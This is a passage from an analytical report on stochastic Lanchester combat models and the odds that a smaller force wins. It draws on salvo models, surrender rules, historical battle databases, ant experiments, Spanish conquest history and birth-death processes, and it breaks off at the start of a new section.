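Once a side has been wiped out in some runs, the winners in those runs still count towards the average but have nobody left to shoot. Average losses therefore slow, and the average forces depart from the curve. Klemm represents this with an extra term in Lanchester's equations, equal to the contribution of survivors from finished battles. *Stochastic conditional and unconditional warfare* (2002) likewise finds that the two models agree for large groups under the square law as long as both sides' chances of extinction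 are negligible.

Fire into an area behaves differently because losses depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two numbers are uncorrelated. According to the 2002 article, the random and deterministic versions of linear warfare therefore agree only as the covariance between the group sizes approaches zero.

Klemm measured the discrepancy in small square-law battles. In one, 40 fighters faced 40 who were twice as good. By the time Lanchester's equations put the weaker side at zero, it still had an average of 3.2 fighters, while the stronger side had 0.2 fewer than the 28.3 predicted. Across Klemm's examples, the discrepancy was negligible in the first half of the deterministic battle and largest when the forces were closely matched. The losing side's discrepancy was also smaller when both sides broke off early.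 Klemm concluded that a random model adds little when forces are large and far from equal.

Williams and McIlroy's figures show how close to equal the two sides have to be. The table gives the average number of survivors, whichever side wins, when 16,384 gunmen split into two groups. The chances of winning are this report's own calculations from Kingman's formula.

| Forces | Larger side wins | Average survivors | Lanchester's prediction |
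|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 against 8,192 | 50% | 904 | 0 |
| 8,200 against 8,184 | 59% | 915 | 512 |
| 8,224 against 8,160 | 81% | 1,059 | 1,024 |
| 8,320 against 8,064 | 99.97% | 2,024 | 2,048 |
| 8,704 against 7,680 | almost 100% | 4,093 | 4,096 |

Once the lead reaches 256, twice the square root of 16,384 (fourth row), Lanchester's prediction is off by only about 1%. According to Kearney and Martin, when one side is overwhelmingly likely to win, the number of survivors in any single battle will probably also be close to the deterministic number. In an even fight, the average number of survivors is a poor guide to either side's fate, since one side has several hundred survivors and the other has none.

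Turner (2007), in *Convergence of Markov processes near saddle fixed points*, calculated when an even fight departs from the curve. Early on, chance creates a gap of roughly √m between two sides of m fighters each. With time measured in units of the average time one gunman takes to hit somebody, Lanchester's equations have the total force shrinking like e^(−t) and any gap growing like e^t. The gap becomes similar in size to the remaining forces when √m e^t ≈ m e^(−t), at around t = ¼ ln m. Each side then has about m × m^(−1/4) = m^(3/4) fighters left, the same power as in the OK Corral model. Turner shows that related processes with different rates of growth and decay can produce any power between 1/2 and 1.

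With 8,192 gunmen on each side, the departure comes after about 2.25 units of time, when roughly a tenth of each side is left. With ten on each side, it comes after about 0.6 units, when more than half are left.

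## What kinds of chance help a small force most?

The 1-in-300-trillion chance that 200 fighters beat 300 of equal quality depends on four assumptions: each side's quality is fixed in advance, the waits between hits are memoryless, fighters are removed one at a time, and neither side gives up. If the smaller side's quality is uncertain instead, its chance can rise to nearly 6%. Relaxing the other three can also change the odds a great deal, but may help either side.

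### Luck that strikes a whole side

Suppose nobody knows beforehand how well the 200 will fight. They may have good cover, too little sleep or faulty ammunition, and any of these would affect the whole force. Let q, their quality relative to the enemy's, be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 200 are equally likely to be better or worse than the enemy, and q lies between 0.61 and 1.65 about two times in three.

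Under Lanchester's square law, the 200 win if q is more than 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, which is 1.62 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve, so the 200 have about a 5.2% chance of winning. The calculation uses the ratio of the forces, not their sizes, so the chance is the same for 200,000 against 300,000.

The table adds this uncertainty to the individual luck of the random square-law battle. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations.

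| Forces | Smaller side wins, equal quality | Smaller side wins, uncertain quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 22.5% | 25% |
| 30 against 20 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 300 against 200 | 1 in 300 trillion | 5.7% |
| 3,000 against 2,000 | practically zero | 5.3% |

The smaller side gets most of its chance from individual luck in a fight of three against two, but nearly all of it from shared luck in a fight of 3,000 against 2,000.

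The result is very sensitive to the assumed spread. For large forces at the same odds, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the chance of winning from 5.2% to 0.06%, while increasing it to 1 raises the chance to 21%. The result also depends on the type of fight. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the 200 win about 21% of the time under the linear law, where they need only 1.5 times the enemy's quality. They win about 41% of the time if they can hide while the 300 are exposed.

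Shared luck helps whichever side would otherwise lose, which isn't always the smaller one. If the 200 were typically three times as good as the enemy, they would be the favourites, but a spread of 0.5 would make them lose about 28% of the time.

Luck has the largest effect when it helps one side while hurting the other, because luck that affects both armies equally cancels out. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) models luck with random switches that turn a whole side's fire on or off, and its simulations compare independent switches with switches that tend to take opposite positions. Suppose the spread of 0.5 in the lognormal example comes from equal and independent variation on the two sides. If good luck for one side always came with equally bad luck for the other, the spread would rise to 0.71 and the smaller side's chance to about 13%.

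Luck also helps a small force more when it lasts longer. Karmeshu and Jaiswal (1986), in *A Lanchester-type model of combat with stochastic rates*, let the kill rates switch at random during the battle and found that this tends to destabilise the system. They also analysed rates that fluctuate very quickly compared with the pace of the battle. When changes are quick, good and bad spells can offset each other. If the 200 drew a new quality four times in the battle and the average counted, their chance would fall from 5.2% to well below 1%.

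A simulation of very large armies shows how much a few bad days can matter. McLennan-Smith, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic processes in a discrete model of ground combat*, pitted 350,000 attackers against 200,000 defenders. On average, the attackers lose 1.5 soldiers for each defender lost. If that ratio never varies, they win with about 50,000 left. When the ratio fluctuates from day to day, they sometimes lose, and they lose more often as the fluctuations grow. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its results and discussion describe a fall in the attackers' chance of winning.)

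In the two runs that McLennan-Smith and colleagues describe in detail, the first few days settled the outcome. In one, the defenders had better exchanges than usual for eleven days, and the attackers' successes came too late to save them. But the model slightly favours the defenders, because the ratio cannot fall below 0.1 and so spends more time above its average than below it. This floor accounts for some of the smaller side's gain.

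### Weapons that can kill early

The standard model assumes memoryless, exponential waits between kills, which is unrealistic if aiming and reloading take a fairly regular time. *A New Formulation of Lanchester Combat Theory* therefore proposed starting from the probability distribution of the time a fighter needs to make a kill.

*Some Two-on-Two Homogeneous Stochastic Combats* (Gafarian and Manion, 1989) analyzes battles of two against two. In its main example, each gunman on side A fires ten shots per unit of time, and each shot has a one-in-ten chance of killing. Each gunman on side B fires only about 1.1 shots per unit of time, but each shot has a nine-in-ten chance of killing. Every gunman therefore averages one kill per unit of time, and the exponential model gives each side an even chance of winning. With more regular gaps between shots, side A wins about 59% of the time and side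 B about 41%.

Side A has the advantage because its gunmen can kill sooner. Their first shots come after about 0.1 units of time on average, and side B's after 0.9. Side A's gunmen also have more long runs of misses, which keeps the two sides' average kill times equal, but a gunman who has already won doesn't need the later shots. In a duel between a gunman with exponential kill times and one who always needs exactly the average time, the gunman with exponential times wins about 63% of the time, by this report's calculation.

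This kind of randomness doesn't average out in larger forces. Gafarian and Manion also simulated battles as large as 100 against 50 and found that the exponential model's percentage error grew with the size of the battle. A likely reason is that every gunman on a side has the same kind of delay before the first shot, so side A's advantage works like a head start for the whole force. This helps a small force if its own weapons can strike early and hurts it if the enemy's can.

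Few exact results exist for large battles with kill times of this kind. A single two-against-two case took two to three hours to compute on a mainframe, and *A fast approximation of homogeneous stochastic combat* (1995) describes exact solutions as impractical beyond four against four. In *The validity of assumptions underlying current uses of Lanchester attrition rates* (1987), Ancker and Gafarian concluded that many common beliefs about how such models relate to Lanchester's equations were wrong.

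### Salvos and mutual destruction

A fleet can lose half its ships in one exchange of missiles. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) adds chance to a model that Wayne Hughes published in 1995. In the model, both fleets fire at the same moment, each shoots down some of the incoming missiles, and the rest do damage.

In one example, two fleets of six ships attack each other. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and intercepts two, and two hits put a ship out of action. Twelve missiles get through to each fleet, so in Hughes's model both lose all six ships. In Armstrong's random version, this happens only 29% of the time. Each fleet has a 25% chance of being the sole survivor, and in the other 21% of cases both have surviving ships.

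Armstrong also works through a deadlier case, with eight missiles and three interceptors per ship, a 68% success rate for each, and an average of three hits needed to disable a ship. With seven ships against six, the larger fleet has a 67% chance of winning in the first exchange, close to its 68% chance in the square-law battle, where ships sink one at a time. But by this report's calculation from Armstrong's formulas, the smaller fleet wins only about 1% of the time, compared with 32% in the square-law battle. In about 30% of exchanges, both fleets lose every ship.

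When two fleets fire salvos simultaneously, each ship's missiles are already in the air when the enemy's arrive, so a lucky hit can't protect the smaller fleet by disabling an enemy ship before it fires. Simultaneous salvos are therefore bad for a small force's survival, but they still give it a fair chance of destroying the enemy.

Firing first makes a great difference. *Salvo Combat with Sequential Fire* (Armstrong, 2013) studies battles in which one side attacks and only the other side's survivors shoot back. If the six ships in the example above fire first, they destroy all seven opponents without loss about 31% of the time. They can also win some of the battles in which a few enemy ships survive to return fire.

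Armstrong proves that a fleet expected to be annihilated is more likely to have survivors if the results vary more, while a fleet expected to have survivors benefits from less variation. He suggests that an inferior navy might seek rough weather and use experimental weapons and unorthodox tactics. It should also concentrate on either attack or defence, because a balanced mix leaves it outclassed at both.

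An error that affects a whole salvo, such as firing it in the wrong direction, adds variation to the outcome. Armstrong (2011), in *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model*, splits each missile's chance of success into an individual part and a shared part. Two missiles that each hit half the time average one hit per salvo, whether or not their results are linked. But both miss in 25% of salvos if they are independent, and in 50% if they always succeed or fail together.

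In an intermediate case, the shared part succeeds 71% of the time and each missile then has a 70% chance of hitting. The whole salvo fails at least 29% of the time, however many missiles it contains. This gives a small fleet a chance of surviving a salvo that would otherwise overwhelm it. When Armstrong simulated salvos with linked missiles, the original model underestimated the standard deviation of losses by about 29%, because it treats every missile as independent.

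Simultaneous fire also makes coordination valuable. *A Simple Probabilistic Combat Model* (2016), from Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models battles fought in waves. In one example, ten fighters with a 15% chance of killing per shot face five with a 50% chance. If each fighter picks a target at random, some shots go to targets that others are already hitting. By this report's calculation, the five lose about 10% of their expected first-wave kills this way, while the ten lose only about 5%. Lincoln Laboratory concludes that the smaller side needs to avoid wasting shots.

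### Deciding when to stop

The rule for when a side gives up can change who wins, even when the fighting stays the same. Jaiswal, Sangeeta and Gaur (1995) calculated win probabilities, survivors and battle length under several such rules, for aimed fire, area fire and smart weapons.

The surrender rule's effect depends on how close each side starts to surrendering. With eight ships against nine, Hankin's rule of surrendering when two ships behind cuts the smaller fleet's chance of winning from 34% to 24%, because that fleet starts one ship behind, halfway to surrender. If very large fleets surrender when k ships behind, a fleet that starts one ship ahead wins with probability (k + 1)/(2k), which is 67% when k is three and 55% when k is ten.

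The smaller side can benefit if both sides give up after losing half their strength. By this report's calculation, four fighters then beat six about 19% of the time, compared with 14% in a fight to the finish. The battle ends sooner, so the larger side has less time to recover from early bad luck.

A small force gains most when it will accept heavier losses than its enemy. Suppose the 200 fight to the last, but the 300 withdraw once they have lost 75. Under the deterministic square law, the 300 would need to lose about 76 to destroy the 200, so they withdraw just before winning. The 200 have 25 people left, and the 300 have 225. In the random version, the 200 win about 55% of the time, by this report's calculation. Winning here means only that the other side withdrew, and the larger force still has more people alive.

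### The three-to-one rule

According to a well-known military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, found three contradictory versions of what the rule implies about losses at that ratio. In one, the two sides lose the same fraction of their forces, in another they lose the same number, and in the third the attacker loses only a third as many as the defender.

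Moshe Kress and Irit Talmor examined the 3:1 rule in 1999 with a Markov chain version of Lanchester's model. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, use Kress and Talmor's definition of the attacker's chance of winning and their way of choosing the defender's advantage. Both pairs treat three to one as the break-even ratio when the armies are otherwise comparable, and use the deterministic square law to calculate how much more effective each defender must be than an attacker. If both sides tolerate the same fraction of losses, each defender must be nine times as effective, because three squared is nine. If the attackers give up after losing 30% and the defenders after losing 50%, the figure drops to 6.12 times.

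Liang and Zhong model the armies as two particles pushed by random forces, and estimate the probability of each outcome of the battle. They start with 60 attackers and 20 defenders. If both sides have the same tolerance for losses, the attackers are more likely than not to win when the defenders are less than nine times as effective, and more likely to lose when the defenders are more than nine times as effective. In both cases, the attackers' chance of winning is closer to 50% in longer battles. When the defenders tolerate heavier losses, they keep an advantage even if they are somewhat less than 6.12 times as effective. Liang and Zhong conclude that the three-to-one rule holds only for some combinations of effectiveness and tolerance, and report that Kress and Talmor reached the same conclusion.

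Liang and Zhong also found that the size of the armies made no difference to the chance of winning, but in the standard random battle it does. Suppose each defender is six times as effective as an attacker and both sides fight to the last. By this report's calculation, attackers who outnumber defenders three to one win about 62% of the time with 6 against 2, 91% with 60 against 20, and almost always with 600 against 200.

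The difference comes from how Liang and Zhong model randomness. In the standard model, the variance of the attackers' losses in a short time is proportional to the number of defenders shooting. Liang and Zhong multiply this by the number of attackers as well, because their derivation assigns each attacker the probability that any attacker is hit. Random swings then grow in proportion to the size of the armies, as they do with shared luck. This might reasonably describe confusion that affects an entire army, but it doesn't follow from independent hits on individual soldiers.

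Tolerance for losses also matters in the standard model. This report calculated the odds for 60 attackers against 20 defenders who are each six times as effective. The attackers' chance of winning falls from 91% to about 81% if both sides give up after losing 30% of their people. It falls to about 50% if the attackers still give up at 30% but the defenders hold on until they have lost half. The same three-to-one advantage can therefore be comfortable or barely enough, depending on when each side would stop.

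### Luck during the battle and ignorance before it

The 5.2% chance for 200 against 300 can describe two situations. The quality of the 200 may change from battle to battle, perhaps with the weather, or it may be fixed but unknown. A forecaster would give the same odds for a single battle in both cases.

The difference appears when similar forces fight repeatedly. If quality changes independently each time, the smaller side has about a 66% chance of winning at least one of twenty battles. If its quality is fixed but unknown, it has a 5.2% chance of winning nearly all of them and a 94.8% chance of winning almost none. One upset would then be strong evidence that the smaller side is much better than it looked, and the forecaster should expect it to win again.

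Scouting and test engagements can reduce a forecaster's ignorance, but they can't be used to predict the weather in a later battle. The forecaster's ignorance also doesn't make a small force stronger. It raises the estimated chance of an upset only because the force may already be good enough to win.

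## Do real fights follow these odds?

Outnumbered armies win far more often than the random square-law model predicts. In 243 battles fought between 1600 and 1900, the side with fewer troops won or at least avoided defeat about 46% of the time. Most of those armies had thousands or tens of thousands of soldiers. At that size, a side outnumbered by even a tenth has practically no chance of winning in the model.

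### How often the smaller army wins

Much of the evidence goes back to a compilation of 600 land battles from 1600 to 1973, which, according to the Dupuy Institute, researchers prepared for the US Army in 1983. The Institute has since built larger databases. Its 2019 paper, *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900*, covers field battles, most of them over within a day, and groups them by the ratio of attackers to defenders. Outnumbered attackers won 54% of their 94 battles, while attackers with equal or greater numbers did only slightly better, winning 59% of theirs. Attackers won seven of the 13 battles in which the defenders had at least twice as many troops.

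Outnumbering the enemy mattered more in the twentieth century. The Dupuy Institute's *Category Force Ratios* gives results for more than 650 engagements between 1904 and 1991. Most were from the Second World War, and most were fought by divisions, units of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers. Attackers won 39% of the time when they were outnumbered, 74% when they outnumbered the defenders by at least three to one, and in all 22 engagements where they outnumbered them by more than eight to one.

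The counts in this table were worked out for this report from the Institute's percentages. The last column includes draws and a few fights at equal numbers.

| Battles | Outnumbered attackers who won | Attackers with more troops who failed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 | 51 of 94 (54%) | 61 of 149 (41%) |
| American Civil War only | 2 of 14 (14%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| 1904–1991 | 34 of 88 (39%) | about 190 of 565 (34%) |

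The twentieth-century figures also include some limited attacks, in which a large force sent only a battalion forward to probe the enemy. Removing 102 such cases raises the success rate of outnumbered attackers to 47%, because all the outnumbered attacks among them had failed.

Real armies usually stop fighting long before they run out of soldiers. The previous section showed that quitting early can give luck more influence, but the effect is small in armies of this size. If independent hits cause 1,000 casualties on average, the actual number will be within about 32 of that average two-thirds of the time. A 3% difference in casualties can decide a very close battle, but it is too small to explain why defenders facing twice their number so often hold.

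Uncertain quality can produce upsets at any scale, but the square law requires an enormous amount of it to match the historical record. In the twentieth-century data, attackers with between 2 and 2.5 times the defenders' numbers failed to win about 29% of the time. If the two sides' quality is equal on average but varies from battle to battle, this report calculates that matching that 29% under the square law requires a difference of one standard deviation to make one side about 18 times as good as the other. Under the linear law, the figure is about four times, which is easier to believe. Upsets are therefore probably so common both because armies differ in more than their numbers and because an advantage in numbers is worth less than the square law implies.

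### Quality, ground and surprise

The fighting between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943 shows how much quality can matter. The Dupuy Institute compared 73 engagements around Kharkov and Kursk. When attackers were anywhere from clearly outnumbered to about equal in number, the Germans succeeded in four of five attacks and the Soviets in three of ten. When attackers outnumbered defenders by nearly two to one or more, the Germans succeeded in all 21 attacks and the Soviets in five of nine. The Institute concludes that German divisions were two or three times as good as their opponents at the time. Some of these samples are very small, but the Germans were consistently more successful, which a lasting difference in quality would produce and luck that changed from battle to battle probably would not.

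The two armies in the American Civil War had similar weapons, training and doctrine, and many of their officers had attended the same military academy. The Institute considers them about as evenly matched as any in history. Outnumbered attackers won only two of 14 battles, but attackers with more troops failed in 21 of 35. Most upsets therefore happened when the smaller force was defending, probably because defenders can choose their ground and fire from cover.

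Trevor Dupuy, the American military historian after whom the Institute is named, went further and held that superior "combat power" always wins. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019) defines combat power as the product of the strength of the troops and weapons, the circumstances of the battle (including terrain, surprise and defensive posture), and the force's fighting effectiveness. Dupuy argued that when all of these are counted, every outnumbered winner had the greater combat power.

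That claim is difficult to test. Dupuy estimated an army's effectiveness partly by comparing how well it fought with what would be expected from its numbers and circumstances. An army that was merely lucky would therefore score high, and its victory would look like the result of superior combat power. The 1943 figures are better evidence, because the same army repeatedly outperformed its numbers.

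Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, attributes the results of battles mainly to how armies use their forces. Biddle argues that since about 1900, firepower has been so deadly that troops have had to rely on cover, concealment, dispersion and suppressive fire. An army that can't do this loses its soldiers before their numbers can make a difference. Superior numbers can therefore be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on how skilfully each side fights. Biddle's main example of a well-equipped army that fought badly is Iraq's in 1991. Before that war, even the closest forecast of American casualties was more than double the true figure.

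### Battles that never happened

Outnumbered generals with poor troops and no chance of surprise usually try to avoid battle, and the battles they avoid don't appear in historical records. According to the Dupuy Institute, one reason outnumbered attackers did so well before 1900 is that they often attacked because they had better morale, training, experience or position. The 54% success rate therefore applies to outnumbered forces that chose to attack. A force picked at random and made to attack would presumably do worse.

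Commanders can also misjudge their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. These figures are for wars rather than battles, but they suggest that the advantage of choosing when to fight depends on how well a side can predict the result.

The choice of which battles to study introduces another bias. In *Butcher's Bills*, Hickman (2023) complains that most researchers look only at major or decisive battles, and reviews several studies whose results make numbers look unimportant. Sean Clark divided 618 major battles from across recorded history into eight periods and found that the larger army won most battles only in the twentieth century. Another group took 143 major French battles from Wikipedia and found that France tended to win against larger armies.

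Hickman instead collected 945 engagements from the wars of 1792 to 1815, including raids and skirmishes, and found that the side with more troops was more likely to win. The effect was statistically clear. Hickman's model also included whether Napoleon was in command, where the fighting took place and how many national armies took part, but it predicted results only slightly better than a model with no information about the engagement. Napoleon's presence multiplied the odds of a better French result by about five, by this report's calculation from the published coefficient.

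### Winning and losing troops are different questions

Studies of numerical superiority seem to contradict each other. *On the production of victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2003) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial to success throughout, though leadership, morale and surprise also mattered. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long) used a corrected version of the same family of data and found no significant effect of numbers.

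The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Rotte and Schmidt looked at who won, while Biddle and Long looked at the ratio of attacker to defender casualties in 223 battles since 1900. Numbers, weapons and democracy together explained only 4% of the variation in this ratio. Adding education, relations between soldiers and their government, and a rough measure of culture raised the figure to 42%. Biddle and Long warn that the culture measure may reflect something other than culture, since some of its categories cover only a few countries in a few wars.

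Both results fit the linear law, under which the ratio of losses depends only on quality, not numbers. The larger side still tends to win, because it can sustain the same losses for longer. Under the square law, a larger force should also lose fewer people for each enemy it hits, but Biddle and Long found no sign of that. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, did find this pattern in the American Civil War, where the ratio of losses varied inversely with the ratio of numbers, but the analysis covers only 28 open-field battles.

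The data also contain many errors. In 1984, Army reviewers checked 159 entries for eight battles in an early version of the database and judged 67% of them wrong and another 18% questionable. The Army later corrected the database twice. Biddle and Long then checked 33 entries against official histories and found six that were off by at least 20%. They also removed battles that the database had counted twice. Random errors in troop numbers weaken the measured link between numbers and results, so superior numbers may matter more than these studies suggest.

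### Fitting the laws to casualties

Win rates are a crude test, because many different models could produce the same percentage of upsets. Researchers can use casualty records to test the rules for losses directly. Wiper, Pettit and Young point out in *Inferencia bayesiana para algunas leyes de Lanchester* that the deterministic laws are no use for this kind of inference. Stochastic versions give every possible casualty count a probability, so a researcher can work out which version makes the recorded counts most likely.

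Wiper, Pettit and Young (2000), in *Bayesian inference for a Lanchester type combat model*, did this for the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. They began with a range of plausible laws and fighting qualities and used the casualty figures to update the probability of each. Jerome Bracken had earlier favoured the linear law, but they found that a logarithmic law, or a mixture of the two, fitted his data better. With another version of the data, they found more support for a more extreme law but could not rule these out. They also cautioned that the campaign did not satisfy the basic assumptions of Lanchester's models.

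Under the logarithmic law, each side's losses depend on its own number and the enemy's quality, but not on how many enemies there are:

dx/dt = −b x

dy/dt = −a y

An army twice as large loses twice as many people, perhaps because it exposes twice as many targets. The rate at which each side loses a share of its force therefore depends only on the enemy's quality. If both sides give up after losing the same share, the better army wins regardless of numbers. This is wrong for ten people against a million, but it roughly matches battles before 1900, in which numbers had only a weak effect.

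Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, tested the laws on more than a thousand battles from 1620 to 1905. The simulations drew a new ratio of fighting quality for every battle, ran each law until one side had suffered its historical casualties, and measured the gap between simulated and real losses. Rubio-Campillo ran each law a million times for each of four periods and kept the runs with the closest match.

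The best match was a logarithmic law in which armies fight less effectively as they tire. The square law never appeared among the selected runs, even under the loosest standard. The ranking of the other laws is less certain, because the linear and ordinary logarithmic laws did much better under the loosest standard than under the strictest.

Rubio-Campillo also estimated how much better one side fought than the other. The average advantage was about 2.4 to one in the seventeenth century, about 1.9 from 1702 to 1860 and about 1.6 from 1861 to 1905. Armies may have become more alike as training and weapons became standardised. But Rubio-Campillo defined the better side in each battle as the one that lost a smaller share of its troops, so the advantage includes surprise, good ground and any luck that affected the whole army, as well as skill.

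None of these models explains why a side stops fighting. Weiss (1966), in *Combat Models and Historical Data*, found Lanchester's equations of only limited use for analyzing the American Civil War. Weiss instead built a model in which the chance of winning depends solely on each side's ability to fight on after losing a given share of its force. Rotte and Bauer found that the decision to stop depends less on how a side compares with its enemy than on how far its own position has worsened since the battle began. Both results fit the earlier example of 200 fighters who outlast 300 by accepting heavier losses.

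### Ants, chimpanzees and video games

Animals and video games allow experiments that would be impossible with armies. In 2005, Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams published the first quantitative test of the square law on animals. They pitted groups of fire ants against each other in different ratios and counted the dead. A group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, as in the linear law.

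Lanchester's laws also imply that cramped ground helps a small force. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery and colleagues (2023) began by testing this in the strategy game Age of Empires II. They matched small armies of a strong infantry unit, the Teutonic Knight, against larger armies of weaker soldiers. The knights did better on maps with obstacles than on featureless ones.

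Lymbery and colleagues then repeated the contest with real ants, pitting a fixed number of large Australian meat ants against varying numbers of smaller Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in complex arenas than in open ones. *Ant warfare*, an account from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compares the result to the Spartans holding a narrow pass at Thermopylae.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, researchers staged fights between fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some in open arenas and some in tubes. The setting did not significantly affect the death rate for colonies with many small workers. These experiments also measured deaths rather than how often the weaker side won, so they test the rules for losses but not the predicted chance of an upset.

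Chimpanzees seem to consider numbers before they fight. Researchers played a stranger's call to wild chimpanzees and watched whether they approached. In 2002, Michael Wilson, Nicholas Britton and Nigel Franks reported that a model based on the square law predicted the animals' willingness to join a contest in these experiments. According to the model, a group should fight only if it outnumbers its rivals by at least 1.5 to one. If animals avoid fights at worse odds, observers will see few upsets, even if small groups would sometimes have won.

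Lanchester's laws work better in games, where the rules are closer to the laws' assumptions. In 2015, Marius Stanescu, Nicolas Barriga and Michael Buro used a Lanchester model to predict battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Their program learned the strength of each unit type from earlier battles and accurately predicted new ones in a simulator. When a StarCraft-playing program used these predictions to decide whether to attack or retreat, it won more often than a version that simulated each fight. Game units have fixed strengths and do not panic, so their battles lack much of what makes human battles unpredictable.

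### Conquests by a few hundred men

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, with an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. If the Spaniards had fought a pitched battle against just 5,000 people, each Spaniard would have needed to be nearly 900 times as effective as each opponent to match them under the square law, or 30 times as effective under the linear law. Individual luck could not have made up for that disadvantage.

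They did not fight that battle. Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for war, and the Spaniards attacked from the surrounding buildings with horses, steel weapons and guns. Most of the people in the square could barely fight back, and the army outside did not intervene. Luck played a part, but it affected all the Spaniards together. If Atahualpa had brought armed troops or attacked the Spaniards on the march, they would all have been in danger at once.

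Pánfilo de Narváez left Spain in 1527 with about 600 people to conquer Florida. The expedition had lost about a third of them to storms and desertions by the time it landed. Narváez then marched inland with 300 men and lost contact with the ships. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks by local people destroyed the force, and only four of the 300 reached Mexico City, eight years after the landing. In 1526, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón had taken about 600 colonists to the coast north of Florida. He died there within months, and only about 150 returned.

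Far more people have heard of Pizarro than of Narváez or Ayllón, and this makes conquest by a small force look easier than it was. Suppose that one expedition in ten succeeds, and that people remember every success but only one failure in ten. Out of 100 expeditions, they remember ten successes and nine failures, so the apparent success rate is 53%. At least one success is also likely if enough groups try. With a 10% chance each, 20 independent expeditions have an 88% chance of at least one conquest. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often Spanish expeditions succeeded.

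Some famous conquests credited to small forces were won with a lot of help. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing Aztec enemy. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's people. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war among the Incas and later gained help from peoples who resented Inca rule. In Lanchester's terms, allies add to a side's numbers, while disease and civil war reduce the enemy's, so counting only the Spaniards greatly exaggerates the odds they overcame.

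Hernando de Soto's career shows how much depended on these circumstances. De Soto was one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca and returned to Spain rich. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men, several times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca, and with the same advantages of horses and steel. But the region had no single ruler whose capture could disable an empire, and de Soto never gained a lasting alliance against a common enemy. The expedition conquered nothing. De Soto died during it, and about half of his men reached Mexico in 1543.

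## How does the ability to reproduce change a small force's odds?

In all the battles so far, a force could only shrink, but one that can reproduce may also grow. Five units that survive the dangerous early period may become fifty, and bad luck rarely destroys fifty units one at a time. The chance of growing that large depends equally on how quickly the units multiply and how the other side removes them.

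### Adding births to the chain

A birth-death process is a Markov chain in which a population rises or falls by one unit at a time. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, credit the first models to Yule, Feller and Kendall, who wanted to account for chance in the growth of biological populations. They also mention Watson and Galton's 1874 study of how human families die out.

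Suppose a population of n units gains units at the rate Bₙ and loses them at the rate Dₙ. The next change is then a gain with probability Bₙ/(Bₙ + Dₙ) and a loss otherwise. The extinction probability, uₙ, is the chance that a population starting from n units ever reaches zero. It follows from looking one step ahead, as in Brown's recursion for battles:

uₙ = (Bₙ uₙ₊₁ + Dₙ uₙ₋₁) / (Bₙ + Dₙ)

with u₀ = 1. Brown could start with the smallest battles and work upwards, because every loss led to a smaller battle. Here a gain leads to a larger population, so each answer depends on one that nobody has worked out yet. Rearranging the equation gets round this:

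uₙ − uₙ₊₁ = (Dₙ/Bₙ) × (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ)

The bracket on the right is the amount by which the nth unit lowers the risk of extinction, here called the unit's worth. The next unit's worth is this amount multiplied by Dₙ/Bₙ, so the first unit's worth determines all the others. If a very large population is practically safe, all the units together lower the risk from one to zero. Their worths therefore add up to one, which gives the worth of the first.

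Bansaye and Méléard (2015), in *Some stochastic models for structured populations*, prove a general condition for certain extinction. It depends on a sum with one term for each population size, which is the product of the ratios D₁/B₁, D₂/B₂ and so on up to that size. If the sum is infinite, extinction is certain from any starting size; otherwise the population has some chance of surviving, which the paper gives an exact formula for.

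### When the defence finds each unit separately

In the simplest case, each unit sets up new ones at the rate b and the defence finds and removes each unit at the rate d, however many others there are. A population of n then gains at the rate b n and loses at the rate d n. The ratio is d/b at every size, so each unit is worth d/b times as much as the one before. For the worths to add up to one, the first has to be worth 1 − d/b, which leaves

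extinction probability from n units = (d/b)ⁿ

The formula holds because each starting unit starts its own family, no family affects any other, and the population dies out only if all n families do.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new units that one unit sets up before the defence removes it. Here R = b/d, and a single unit's family dies out with probability 1/R. If R is 1.25, that probability is 0.8, so one unit has a 20% chance of founding a lasting population. Five units have a 67% chance and ten have 89%.

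If R is one or less, extinction is certain, however large the starting population. This is true even when R is exactly one, where gains and losses balance and the average population stays constant. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* gives the chance that a family descended from one unit has died out by time t in this case as b t/(1 + b t), where b is the rate at which each unit produces new ones. After ten times the average wait for a new unit, ten families in eleven have died out. The survivors average eleven units each, which keeps the overall average at one.

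### When the defence removes units at a fixed rate

Another kind of defence has a limited capacity and always uses all of it, so it removes C units per day whether the population has three units or three hundred, as in aimed fire under the square law. The following model is this report's own derivation from Bansaye and Méléard's formula and does not describe any particular defence.

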